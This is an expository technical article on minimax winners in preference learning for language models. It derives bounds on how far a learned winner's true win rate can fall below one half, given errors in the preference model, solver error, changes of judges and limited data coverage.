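# From a learned preference model to true win rates: error bounds for minimax winners

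## What is a minimax winner, and what does it promise?

A minimax winner is a way of choosing among alternatives, possibly by lottery, that no other way of choosing beats more than half the time in head-to-head comparison. The idea comes from voting theory, where the alternatives are candidates and the comparisons are majority votes. Researchers now also apply it to language models, where the alternatives are the answers a model could give, and people (or another model standing in for them) pick the better of two answers.

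Developers can't ask people to compare every pair of possible answers, so they fit a statistical model to a sample of comparisons and compute that model's minimax winner. By construction, this winner beats or ties every alternative under the fitted model. Whether it also does so according to the actual judges depends on how wrong the model is and on which pairs of answers.

### Judges, responses and win rates

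A prompt is a user's request, and a response is one complete answer to it. A policy, written π, assigns every prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model with fixed sampling settings is a policy, and so is a rule that always returns the same answer.

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the true preference relation P*(a ≻ b) is the probability that a judge drawn at random from a stated population prefers a to b. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for language models. A value of 0.6 may mean that 60% of the judges always prefer a, or that every judge picks a 60% of the time. P* is the same in both cases, but it depends on the population of judges. Doctors and patients comparing two explanations of a diagnosis have different preference relations, and a policy that wins under one can lose under the other.

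The preference relation has to satisfy only one condition, antisymmetry: P*(a ≻ b) + P*(b ≻ a) = 1. A response compared with itself therefore wins with probability one half. The condition rules out "no preference" as an answer, unless a coin flip breaks the tie. It also fails when a judge favours whichever response comes first, unless the procedure averages over both orders.

Win rates between policies are averages of these numbers:

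P*(π ≻ π′) = the average of P*(a ≻ b) over prompts x, with a drawn from π and b drawn independently from π′.

This makes the win rate of a lottery the weighted average of the win rates of its parts. Averaging is harmless when judges compare single responses, but it can fail when they assess a policy as a whole. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with self-driving cars, in which 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one, yet a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either. Averaging the original comparisons could not produce that result. The guarantees for minimax winners cover only the averaged win rate.

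### Why there may be no best response

Voting theorists call a response that beats every other a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner would be the obvious choice, but some sets of preferences have none. Suppose fifteen judges rank three responses from best to worst. Four rank them a, b, c, four rank them b, c, a, and four rank them c, a, b. Of the remaining three judges, one ranks them a, c, b, one c, b, a, and one b, a, c. Each judge is consistent, but nine of the fifteen prefer a to b, nine prefer b to c, and nine prefer c to a, so no response beats both of the others.

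| Win probability of row against column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Uniform mixture of a, b and c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a policy always gives the same response, another response beats it 60% of the time. The uniform mixture of a, b and c wins (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 of the time against a, and the same calculation gives 0.5 against b and c. Any other policy is also a mixture of these three responses, so the uniform mixture wins half the time against it too.

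No other mixture does as well here. If a policy plays the three responses with weights w_a, w_b and w_c, its win rate is 0.5 + 0.1(w_c − w_b) against a, 0.5 + 0.1(w_a − w_c) against b, and 0.5 + 0.1(w_b − w_a) against c. The three differences in parentheses add up to zero, so unless the weights are equal, at least one difference is negative and the policy wins less than half the time against the corresponding response.

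Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that most real electorates have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations, with fifteen voters and preferences of a kind common in political science, in which the probability of having one falls from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty. These percentages shouldn't be applied to responses, which are not candidates on a political spectrum. But a prompt has vastly more than fifty possible responses, so the downward trend is a reason not to assume that cycles like this won't occur.

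The most common model in language-model training does assume them away. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score r and sets

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the response with the higher score is always predicted to win more than half the time. The model therefore cannot represent a cycle, which would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). If it is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair in the table, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. With a finite sample, noise will put one response slightly ahead, and a policy that maximises the score, with no penalty for leaving its starting point, will then return that response every time. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from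 Human Feedback*, raise the same concern about a population split evenly between two options, where a negligible difference in score means that half the judges never get the option they prefer.

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and any policy is available, the response with the highest score beats all others and is the minimax winner. When policies randomise, their average scores are a less reliable guide to which one wins more often. Suppose one policy scores 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, while another always scores 0. The first has the lower average, −1.1, but wins about 66% of comparisons.

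### Why the promise is exactly one half

Formally, a minimax winner is a policy π* that achieves the maximum in

max over π of min over π′ of P*(π ≻ π′).

One can read this as a game. The first player names a policy, the second replies with the policy most damaging to it, and the first player's payoff is the win rate of its policy against the reply. We write v for the best payoff the first player can guarantee.

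v cannot exceed one half, because the second player can always copy the first player's policy. To show that v is also at least one half, we use John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which says that moving first is no disadvantage in such a game provided both players may randomise. Hence some policy for the second player holds the first to a win rate of at most v, whatever the first player does. By antisymmetry, the same policy played by the first player wins at least 1 − v of the time against any policy. Since v is the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, 1 − v ≤ v, so v is at least one half and therefore exactly one half.

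A minimax winner always exists, and it wins at least half the time against every other policy, even when P* contains cycles. When a Condorcet winner exists, the minimax winner plays it. To verify that a policy is a minimax winner, it is enough to check that it wins at least half the time against each single response, because it then does so against every mixture of them.

The argument needs a set of policies that is closed under mixing. If response length is capped, there are finitely many responses, so the set of all policies meets this condition. The set of neural networks of one fixed size may not, because an even blend of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of that size. Allowing a coin toss to decide which network answers solves this problem.

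The promise is limited in three ways. It only compares the winner with the available responses, so if they are all poor, the winner is poor too. It also holds only before the lottery is drawn. In the table above, the uniform mixture ties with every alternative, but if it produces a, 60% of the judges prefer c. Finally, the promise is an average over prompts. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) defines the winner over a chosen set of policies, which might be all decision trees of some kind, and such a winner can lose on some prompts and make up for it on others. If every policy is allowed, the winner cannot lose on any prompt with positive probability, because a rival could beat it on that prompt, copy it on all the others, and so win on average.

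The minimax winner also shifts with the population of judges. In an example from Munos and colleagues, with the responses relabelled to match the table, one type of judge always prefers c to a, a second always prefers a to b, and a third always prefers b to c. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. With shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.675, and c beats a with probability 0.65. The minimax winner then plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, these probabilities become 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. By contrast, a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score switches from always playing a to always playing c.

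### From voting theory to language models

Voting theorists call a minimax winner a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed a version of the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it again in 1984 and studied it in more detail. According to Brandl and colleagues, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered it since.

The early versions differed in how they used the majority margins. Kreweras kept only the sign of each majority, so a 51% win counted as much as a 99% win. Fishburn allowed a family of rules, including the one that uses the actual margins, and that version guarantees a win rate of at least one half against every alternative. Kreweras's rule can fall short of this. In the population of 30%, 35% and 35%, the majorities form a cycle, so his rule returns the uniform lottery, which beats option a only 49.2% of the time.

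Brandl and colleagues also gave a strong argument for that version. They proved that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency requirements. First, if two electorates choose the same lottery, their union should choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of one alternative should not change the other alternatives' chances, and the copies should divide their joint share as they would if they were the only alternatives. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof from fractions of voters to finite electorates. The second requirement suits language models well because many of the possible responses to a prompt are paraphrases of one another.

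Dudík and colleagues brought the concept into machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner". They were concerned with search engines and recommender systems, where a click reveals which of two rankings a user likes better but not how good either is. Munos and colleagues made it the target for training language models and called it the Nash equilibrium of the preference model. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and here both players use the winner as their strategy. Swamy and colleagues call the same policy the "minimax winner", while *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses Dudík's term.

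### The learned winner and its shortfall

In practice P* is unknown, and the usual procedure has two steps. The first is to fit a learned preference model, P̂, to labelled comparisons. Given two responses, P̂ estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first. Munos and colleagues fit it by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the choices that judges made. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses least squares. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy recovers P* exactly on every pair that the data can contain. Because real data are finite and real models are approximate, P̂ generally differs from P*.

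The second step is to solve for the minimax winner of P̂, called the learned winner, π̂. A linear program can find it when there are only a handful of responses, but a language model has far too many, so training relies on self-play. In the method of Swamy and colleagues, the current policy produces several responses, a judge or preference model compares them, and each response earns a reward equal to its share of wins. Antisymmetry allows one policy to play both sides. The average of the policies over training approaches a minimax winner of whichever relation supplied the comparisons, but never reaches it exactly, and the remaining optimisation error adds to any error in P̂. The definitions below assume that π̂ is an exact winner of P̂, to isolate the effect of errors in the learned model.

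Under P̂, the learned winner wins at least half the time against everything. Under P* it may not. Call any policy π′ against which one measures its true win rate a comparator. The shortfall is

shortfall(π̂) = ½ − min over comparators π′ of P*(π̂ ≻ π′).

The shortfall is zero when π̂ is a true minimax winner, and it is never negative as long as π̂ is one of its own comparators. If P̂ wrongly puts a ahead of both b and c in the fifteen-judge example, then π̂ always plays a, does worst against c, and has a shortfall of 0.1. The shortfall does not measure how closely π̂ resembles a true winner. This is useful because there can be several true winners, and a policy can differ greatly from all of them and still have a small shortfall.

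Published bounds often use another scale. Set ℓ = 2P − 1, so that a certain win is 1, a tie is 0 and a certain loss is −1. Huang and colleagues measure a policy by its two-sided duality gap:

gap(π̂) = max over π of ℓ*(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ*(π̂, π).

The first term is the most any policy can gain against π̂, and the second is π̂'s worst result against any policy. By antisymmetry, these are the same number with opposite signs, so the gap is −2 times the minimum of ℓ*(π̂, π). That minimum is −2 times the shortfall, so the gap is four times the shortfall. Dudík and colleagues use a one-sided measure ε on the same −1 to 1 scale, which equals twice the shortfall.

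| Measure | In terms of the shortfall s | Always playing a in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest true win rate | ½ − s | 0.4 |
| One-sided ε of Dudík and colleagues | 2s | 0.2 |
| Two-sided duality gap on ℓ | 4s | 0.4 |

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) also evaluates policies by a duality gap, and comparing such results requires checking which scale each one uses. A two-sided gap computed on P rather than ℓ is only twice the shortfall. On the ℓ scale, a gap of 0.04 means the policy's worst true win rate is 49%.

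## How much is lost if every pairwise probability is nearly right?

If a learned preference model is off by at most five percentage points on every pair of responses to every prompt, its minimax winner has a true win rate of at least 45% against any policy. In general, the winner's true win rate falls at most ε∞ below 50%, where the uniform error ε∞ is the largest value of |P̂ − P*| over all pairs. Published versions of this bound allow twice that loss, and the difference depends on whether P̂ is antisymmetric.

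A uniform error bound is a strong assumption, because one badly misjudged pair violates it. It is still the best starting point, because the proof is short and shows exactly where the errors affect the result.

### The bound and its proof

The win rate of one policy against another is an average of pairwise probabilities. If each of these is wrong by at most ε∞, then so is their average. Hence, for any two policies,

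|P̂(π ≻ π′) − P*(π ≻ π′)| ≤ ε∞.

The learned winner π̂ is a minimax winner of P̂. If P̂ is antisymmetric, this means that P̂(π̂ ≻ π′) ≥ ½ for every comparator π′, and therefore

P*(π̂ ≻ π′) ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π′) − ε∞ ≥ ½ − ε∞.

So the shortfall is at most ε∞. The number of responses doesn't appear in the bound, and the argument works whether or not P* contains cycles. The argument also covers comparators that nobody considered during training, as long as they choose among responses for which the error bound holds.

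An example with two responses, a and b, shows that the constant can't be improved. Suppose judges truly prefer b to a 54.9% of the time, while the model predicts 49.9%. The uniform error is 0.05, and the learned winner always plays a, which truly beats b 45.1% of the time. As the true figure rises toward 55% with the error fixed at 0.05, the loss approaches 0.05.

### Where the factor of two comes from

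In the corresponding result, Lemma 3 of Dudík and colleagues, the estimated win rate between any two policies is assumed to be within ε′ of the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. A policy that solves the estimated game exactly is then a 2ε′-approximate winner. An error of ε∞ in a probability is an error of 2ε∞ on that scale, which makes the policy a 4ε∞-approximate winner. The shortfall is half their measure of approximation, so it is at most 2ε∞. Bhatia and colleagues obtain the same factor in their Theorem 1.

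One ε′ in the lemma bounds how much the learned policy's win rate can drop from the estimated game to the true one, as in the proof above. The other is needed because even the best policy in the estimated game might win less than half the time against some opponent. A true minimax winner wins at least half the time against every opponent in the true game, so it wins at least 1/2 − ε′ of the time in the estimated game. The best policy there must have a worst-case win rate at least that high.

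Dudík and colleagues need this allowance because their estimate may not be antisymmetric. In each round, the learner sees a prompt, picks a random ordered pair from K actions, and observes a result r of +1 or −1. It writes K²r in the table cell for that ordered pair and zero in all the others, including the cell for the same pair in reverse order. Each table is correct in expectation, but the average of a finite number of them may not be antisymmetric.

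With an antisymmetric estimate, the best achievable worst-case win rate is exactly one half and the second ε′ disappears. Bhatia and colleagues use such an estimate, filling in one half of their table from the other, so their bound for an ordinary minimax winner is twice as large as necessary. But their theorem also covers comparisons along several criteria, such as comfort and speed, where the goal is to bring the win rates on all criteria as close as possible to a target set. How close the best policy can come depends on the unknown preferences, so their proof must also allow for error at the true optimum.

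Without antisymmetry, a learned winner can lose the full 2ε∞. Suppose judges prefer b to a 60% of the time, and a model takes two responses in order and predicts the probability that the first wins.

| Predicted win probability of the first response | Second is a | Second is b |
|---|---|---|
| First is a | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| First is b | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each entry is off by 0.05, including the two that compare a response with itself. Every policy has the same worst predicted win rate, 0.45 against b, so a solver may return the policy that always plays a. That policy's true win rate against b is 0.40, which is 0.10 below the 0.50 that a true minimax winner guarantees, or twice the uniform error.

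The repair is to query the model in both orders and average:

P̄(a ≻ b) = ½ [P̂(a ≻ b) + 1 − P̂(b ≻ a)].

P̄ is antisymmetric by construction. Its error on any pair is half the difference between the errors in the two orders, so it is at most ε∞. In the example, P̄ gives b a 55% chance against a and each response a 50% chance against itself, so the learned winner plays b and loses nothing. Averaging can also reduce the error. If a model's only error is to add 0.05 to the chances of whichever response comes first, averaging cancels it. Averaging requires a second call to the model for each comparison.

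From here on, P̂ is antisymmetric.

### Only some errors hurt

The uniform bound charges the learned winner for the largest error anywhere, but many errors do it no harm. For a comparator that always plays b,

P*(π̂ ≻ b) = P̂(π̂ ≻ b) − Σₐ π̂(a) [P̂(a ≻ b) − P*(a ≻ b)].

The sum is how much P̂ overestimates the learned winner's win rate against b, averaged over the responses that π̂ plays. Since the predicted win rate is at least one half, the shortfall is no larger than the largest of these averages over all b.

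If P̂ underestimates the learned winner, the winner actually does better than the model predicts. A small overestimate doesn't always erase a predicted lead. A policy predicted to beat b 58% of the time still wins 53% of the time if the prediction is 0.05 too high. With ten responses and a learned winner that always plays one of them, only nine of the 45 pairs appear in the formula, and only overestimates of the winner on those nine can cause a loss. Errors on the other 36 pairs affect only which policy becomes the learned winner.

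Errors can also offset each other within a mixture, though the mixture often contains few options. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference tables from a web-search dataset, using a model to simulate users' clicks. In the vast majority of cases, the minimax winner consisted of one or three of the competing ranking systems, and never more than five.

The fifteen-judge cycle from the previous section illustrates the refined bound. Suppose the model predicts 0.65 for a against b, 0.55 for b against c and 0.60 for c against a, when all three true probabilities are 0.60. The uniform error is then 0.05, and the predicted margins over one half are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10. In a three-way cycle, the winner plays each response in proportion to the margin between the other two, so the learned winner plays a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

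| Comparator | Predicted win rate of π̂ | Average overestimate | True win rate of π̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | −0.017 | 0.517 |
| b | 0.500 | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| c | 0.500 | −0.017 | 0.517 |

The uniform bound guarantees a true win rate of at least 0.45, and the learned winner's worst true win rate is 0.467, against b. The model overestimates the win rates of both a and c against b by 0.05. The learned winner plays a or c two thirds of the time and otherwise plays b, which ties with itself, so the average overestimate is 0.033, exactly the shortfall from 0.5.

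### A stable win rate and an unstable policy

In this example, the probability of playing c rises from a third to a half and the probability of playing a falls to a sixth, but the worst win rate drops by only 3.3 points. The policy can even change completely with little loss. If 50.1% of judges prefer a to b and the model predicts 49.9%, an error of 0.002, the winner switches from always playing a to always playing b, but b still wins 49.9% of the time against a.

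Bhatia and colleagues note that a small change in a game's payoffs can change its equilibrium substantially. They credit Dudík and colleagues with showing that, in symmetric games like this one, the equilibrium's payoff still changes little. Both can be true because, by the uniform bound, a small error can only move the winner to a policy that nearly ties with its strongest rivals.

Two developers who fit models to different samples of comparisons may thus end up with very different policies, both close to unbeatable. The distance between the policies is weak evidence of the quality of either model. The bound also doesn't determine features of the answers on which judges are almost evenly split. A penalty for departing from a reference policy makes the winner less sensitive to errors in the model, and under some conditions the loss then grows with the square of the error.

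### When nothing is lost

If a response a* truly beats every rival with probability greater than ½ + ε∞, the shortfall is zero. The learned probability P̂(a* ≻ b) then exceeds ½ for every rival b, so a* is a Condorcet winner of the learned model too, and π̂ always plays it.

With a uniform error of 0.05, this requires a* to win more than 55% of the time against each rival. A lower threshold would not be enough, because in the two-response example at the start, b wins 54.9% of the time and the learned winner still plays a.

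We can't observe the true margins, but a version of the condition uses the learned ones. If a* leads every rival by more than ε∞ under P̂, then it also leads every rival under the true probabilities, and nothing is lost.

When every policy is available, the argument applies to each prompt separately. If 70% of prompts have a response with a sufficient margin and ε∞ is 0.05, a shortfall can occur only on the remaining 30%, so the average shortfall is at most 0.015.

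When the best answer has a paraphrase that ties or nearly ties with it, no single response has a clear margin over all the others, but the argument extends to groups. Suppose every response in a group S truly beats every response outside S with probability greater than ½ + ε∞. Then π̂ plays only responses in S, because otherwise the minimax winner within S would beat π̂ more than half the time under P̂. Any remaining loss comes from errors on pairs within S. If the members of S are paraphrases that truly tie with each other, there is no loss, whichever of them π̂ plays.

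*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, however, that when judges genuinely have no majority favourite, the equilibrium has to be a mixture. In the three-response cycle, the minimax winner is unique and puts weight on all three responses, so even a small error causes some loss if it changes the proportions of the margins. In the web-search data of Dudík and colleagues, as in the voting simulations of the previous section, the share of tables with a Condorcet winner fell as the number of alternatives grew.

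### Errors from the solver and from a change of judges

So far π̂ has been an exact winner of P̂, but in practice a solver stops early. If its policy has a worst predicted win rate of ½ − η, the same proof gives a true win rate of at least ½ − η − ε∞. Lemma 3 of Dudík and colleagues also includes a term like η. A two-sided duality gap of 0.04 under P̂, measured on the ℓ scale, lowers this bound by 0.01.

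More computation doesn't always remove this term. Many solvers add a penalty to stabilise training and thus solve a slightly different game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that this leaves an unavoidable bias in the gap measured in the original game. They study a method without a penalty, optimistic multiplicative weights, which repeatedly shifts probability towards responses that have been winning. After an initial phase, its gap shrinks by a constant factor per step, at a rate that depends on the game. Their proof requires a minimax winner that plays every response with positive probability. A single response that loses to all the others rules this out, and the set of all possible answers to a prompt surely contains one.

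The people who label the data may also differ from the people who will use the model. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), for example, P* represents annotators' preferences, so a guarantee about P* applies to annotators but not necessarily to users. Let δ be the largest difference between the annotators' and users' probabilities on any pair. By the triangle inequality, P̂ is within ε∞ + δ of the users' probabilities, so the guaranteed win rate among users is ½ − η − ε∞ − δ. If the two populations differ in a tenth of their members, δ is at most 0.10.

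In the previous section's example from Munos and colleagues, changing the shares of the three types of judge moves no pairwise probability by more than 0.03. The bound therefore guarantees that the old minimax winner's worst win rate in the new population is at least 47%. The actual figure is 48.5%.

| Source of error | Example | Largest cost in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted probabilities, ε∞ | Every probability within 0.05 of the annotators' | 0.05 |
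| Solver, η | Two-sided gap of 0.04 on the ℓ scale | 0.01 |
| Change of judges, δ | No probability differs by more than 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | Guaranteed win rate of 0.41 | 0.09 |

The losses add up because the bound assumes that all three errors hurt the learned winner against the same comparator. The errors may partly cancel in practice, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

### What a uniform guarantee costs in labels

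The most direct way to bound the error uniformly is to label every pair many times and use the observed frequencies as P̂. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k independent labels differs from the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2kt²). *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same inequality to estimate how often a response beats opponents drawn from the current policy.

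Ten responses form 45 pairs. To have all 45 probabilities within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, it is enough that the 45 failure probabilities add up to at most 0.05:

45 × 2·exp(−2k × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln(1800)/0.005 ≈ 1,500.

That makes 1,500 labels per pair, or 67,500 in total, to guarantee a win rate of 45% on a single prompt. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 quadruples the total to 270,000. With a hundred responses and the original tolerance, each of the 4,950 pairs needs about 2,440 labels, for a total of about 12 million.

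Real studies are far smaller. Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 people to compare all ten pairs of five self-driving policies. If each person gave one label per pair, the same calculation puts every probability within about 0.245 of the truth, which guarantees the learned winner a true win rate of only about 25%. The winner in their data was a single policy. Its margins would be enough to certify it as a true winner only if it had won about 75% of the labels against each rival.

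Bhatia and colleagues also give a general rate. With n labels on randomly chosen pairs of d responses, the error of the learned winner is at most of order √(d²/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Reaching an accuracy of t therefore takes on the order of d²/t² labels. They first show that, with enough data, every pair receives at least half its expected share of labels, and then apply Hoeffding's inequality as above. Because the bound contains an unspecified constant, it shows how the required number of labels grows, but not the number itself.

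More prompts don't necessarily require more comparisons. Dudík and colleagues need on the order of K²·ln|Π|/ε² random comparisons to find an ε-approximate winner among |Π| policies with K actions per prompt. This bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts because their proof requires accurate win rates between policies, averaged over prompts, rather than an accurate probability for each pair of actions on each prompt. The bound still grows with K², however, and for a language model K is the number of possible responses.

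### Can fewer labels be enough?

Bhatia and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their rate up to logarithmic factors, but only for two or more criteria, at least four alternatives and a sample at least of order d⁴ times the number of criteria. They construct two preference tables that are hard to tell apart from data but differ in how close the best policy can get to the target. This can't work with one criterion, because the best guaranteed win rate is then always exactly one half, so the theorem doesn't show that finding an ordinary minimax winner takes d² labels. When the learner can choose each comparison based on earlier results, the number of comparisons needed by another algorithm of Dudík and colleagues grows with K instead of K², although its computing time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies.

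Even with randomly chosen pairs, some preference relations are easier than others. Bhatia and colleagues show that the error can scale as √(σ²d²/n), again up to logarithms, where

σ² = max over b of Σₐ π*(a)² P*(a ≻ b) P*(b ≻ a).

The product P*(a ≻ b) P*(b ≻ a) is the variance of a single label, and the weights are squared because the errors are independent and averaged over the mixture. If the winner spreads its probability over many options, σ² is small. Their example extends rock-paper-scissors to a larger odd number of options, where each option beats half of the others 75% of the time and loses to the other half just as often. The minimax winner is uniform, σ² is roughly 3/(16d), and the required number of labels grows with d instead of d². With eleven options and 1,500 labels per pair, each estimated probability has a standard error of about 0.011, but the estimated win rate of the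 uniform mixture against any one option has a standard error of about 0.003.

This result holds only if the true minimax winner is unique and gives every alternative positive probability. No winner in the web-search data used more than five ranking systems, so no table with six or more could have met the second condition. The driving study didn't meet it either, since its winner for overall preference was one policy out of five. The sample must also exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown P*, so a developer can't check in advance whether there is enough data.

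Developers of language models cannot label every pair of possible responses, so they rely on a fitted model to generalise from the labelled pairs to the rest. Fitting controls the average error on pairs like those in the data, which is a much weaker guarantee than a bound on the error for every pair. A model with an average error of 0.01 can still be wrong by 0.5 on one pair in fifty.

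## What does a small average error guarantee?

A small average error guarantees a small shortfall in the learned winner's true win rate only if the pairs of answers it forms with its comparators are common enough in the data. The shortfall is at most the average error times a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the winner and a comparator produce those pairs than they appear in the data. The coefficient is 1 when both policies' answers are distributed exactly as in the data, but it can exceed a billion when training has moved the policies far from that distribution.

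### Why training controls only an average

The data distribution μ describes how often each prompt and pair of responses appears in the labelled comparisons. Huang and colleagues assume that both responses come from the reference policy π_ref. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) allows the two responses to come from different sources, typically the starting model or a powerful proprietary one.

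Fitting minimises the average loss over the sample, which approximates the average loss over μ. If a pair makes up a millionth of μ, it contributes about a millionth of the terms in that average, so a model can be badly wrong about it at almost no cost. What training can make small is therefore

ε₁ = the average of |P̂ − P*| over μ,

ε₂ = the square root of the average of (P̂ − P*)² over μ.

ε₁ never exceeds ε₂, and because no error exceeds 1, ε₂ never exceeds √ε₁. If ε₁ is 0.01 because the model is wrong by 0.5 on one pair in fifty, ε₂ is 0.07.

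Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) call accuracy at every point an "extremely strong condition" that ordinary supervised learning can't guarantee. Their analysis of *REBEL*, a method that trains policies by regression, assumes only a small average error on the training distribution. Average error depends heavily on the distribution. Ye and colleagues trained a preference model from Gemma-2B, a small language model, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer. It picked the better answer in 96.0% of ordinary chat pairs but only 40.5% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

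### From the data to the policies

The true win rate of π̂ against a comparator π′ is an average over a different distribution, q, in which a comes from π̂ and b comes from π′. As in the uniform bound, the predicted win rate is at least one half, so

½ − P*(π̂ ≻ π′) ≤ average over q of (P̂ − P*).

To relate this to the data, we divide and multiply by μ. Let

w(x, a, b) = π̂(a|x) π′(b|x) / μ(a, b|x)

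be the density ratio, which says how many times more often a pair arises between the two policies than in the data. Then

average over q of (P̂ − P*) = average over μ of w · (P̂ − P*).

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It is exact if the data can contain every pair that the two policies can produce. Otherwise, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

There are two standard ways to separate w from the error. One is to replace w by its largest value, C∞:

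shortfall ≤ C∞ · ε₁.

The other is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares:

shortfall ≤ √C₂ · ε₂, where C₂ = the average of w² over μ.

In both bounds, the coefficient is the largest one over all the comparators.

One factor of w turns an average over μ into an average over q, so C₂ is also the average of w over q. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines the χ² divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, as this average minus 1, so C₂ = 1 + χ²(q‖μ). Huang and colleagues define χ² with an extra factor of one half, so in their notation C₂ = 1 + 2χ².

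Suppose the two policies produce only a tenth of the pairs in the data, in the same proportions as in the data. Then w is 10 on those pairs and 0 elsewhere, and both coefficients are 10. An ε₁ of 0.01 gives a shortfall of at most 0.10, which is reached if all the error is on those pairs. An ε₂ of 0.05 gives a shortfall of at most 0.16. In general, C₂ is at most C∞, because an average can't exceed a maximum. Gao and colleagues use the maximum with the squared error, which gives √C∞ · ε₂. This bound is simpler than √C₂ · ε₂ but never tighter.

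If both responses in the data are independent draws from π_ref, the density ratio is a product of one ratio for each policy. On a given prompt, C₂ then factorises:

C₂(x) = C(π̂, x) · C(π′, x), where C(π, x) = Σₐ π(a|x)² / π_ref(a|x).

A policy identical to π_ref has a factor of 1. If the learned winner and the comparator both have a factor of 10, C₂ is 100 and the bound is 10ε₂.

This multiplication results from allowing cycles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Huang and colleagues compare each policy with π_ref separately, so each term contains only one policy's factor, and the two terms add. They can do this because the score difference between a and b follows from how each compares with a third response. Without scores, we can't infer which of a and b wins from how each fares against π_ref, so the data have to cover the pair itself.

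### One rare response is enough

Suppose π_ref produces a response z with probability 0.001, and each comparison in the data uses two independent draws from π_ref. Judges always prefer any other response to z, but the model predicts that z always wins. The model's predictions are exact on all other pairs.

A pair contains z exactly once with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, so ε₁ is about 0.002 and ε₂ is about 0.045. The learned winner always plays z and loses every comparison with any policy that avoids z, so its guaranteed true win rate is zero.

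If the comparator policy samples from π_ref and redraws whenever it gets z, both coefficients are about 1,001 and the bounds on the shortfall are 2.0 and 1.4. A shortfall can't exceed 0.5, so neither bound is informative.

A small change to the example shows that the bounds can be exact. The error on a pair is the same in either order, so we can count unordered pairs, which halves both coefficients when the two policies have no response in common. If the model also predicts that z wins barely more than half the time, rather than always, the learned winner still plays z, but ε₁ falls to 0.001 and ε₂ to 0.022. Then C∞ · ε₁ and √C₂ · ε₂ both equal the actual shortfall of 0.5.

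The same thing happens if the model overrates every answer in a class with a combined probability of 0.001, such as answers that open by flattering the user, even if each one is rarer than z.

More data from the same source helps slowly. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, and the probability that none of them is z is 0.135. Huang and colleagues use this effect in an example with n comparisons. A good response and a bad one each have probability 1/(2n) under π_ref, and two candidate models differ only in which of these responses they rate as good. For large n, the probability that neither response appears is again about 0.135. When neither appears, both models fit the data equally well, and fitting may select the wrong one. The failure is milder than before because the scores in their example lie between 0 and 1. The bad response still beats the good one 27% of the time,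 a shortfall of 0.23.

A better algorithm can't fully remove the dependence on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a coverage-dependent lower bound on the error of any method that uses only fixed data, assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

### How quickly the bound weakens

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest score, gives intermediate cases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the χ² divergence of the best-of-n policy from π_ref is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Adding 1 gives a factor of at most n²/(2n − 1), with equality when the score has a continuous distribution.

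Suppose the learned winner and its comparators may move as far from π_ref on each prompt as best-of-n does, but no farther. A mixture of two such policies is no farther away, so a minimax winner exists within this set. Each side contributes a factor of n²/(2n − 1), so √C₂ is also n²/(2n − 1). With ε₂ = 0.05, the bounds are:

| n | √C₂ | Largest shortfall | Guaranteed true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
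| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 4.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

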